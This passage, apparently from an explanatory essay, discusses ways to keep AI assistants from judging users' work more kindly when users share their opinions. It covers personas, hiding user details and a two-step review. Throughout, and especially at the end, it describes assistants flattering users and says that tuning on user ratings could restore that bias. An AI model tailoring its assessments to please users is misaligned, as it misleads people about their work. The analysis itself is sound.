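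Reducing the effect should take little away from the persona if the developer separates the character's loyalties from its assessments. A football club's chatbot can tease a rival fan about last weekend's result and still tell fans of either club when a verse of their chant doesn't scan. A conservative persona can say which policy it prefers and then judge two essays on that policy by the same standard. Separation is harder when the assessment is political, such as whether an essay gives enough weight to individual liberty. There, a persona that judged as a neutral reader would no longer give the perspective the developer asked for.

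Removing what a model knows about the user can also make its help worse. A nurse who asks about a drug needs a different answer than a patient does, and ignoring the difference would make the reply less useful and possibly dangerous. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes depends on knowing certain facts instead of hiding them. A reasonable test is whether a competent human reviewer would need the detail to judge the work. A reviewer of the school argument might want to know that the user is writing for a school board, but not how the user votes.

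The two-step review keeps most of the benefit of personalisation, because the model receives the user's details once the list of flaws is complete and can then choose examples that suit the user. The review takes at least two calls to the model instead of one, so the user waits longer and the company pays more. That may be reasonable for a review of someone's work, but it is hard to justify for small talk.

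Users may also like a more even-handed chatbot less. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people were somewhat more satisfied with an assistant that shared their opinion, so a company's user ratings could drop slightly after the change. If the company then tuned the model on those ratings, it could gradually train the old behaviour back in.
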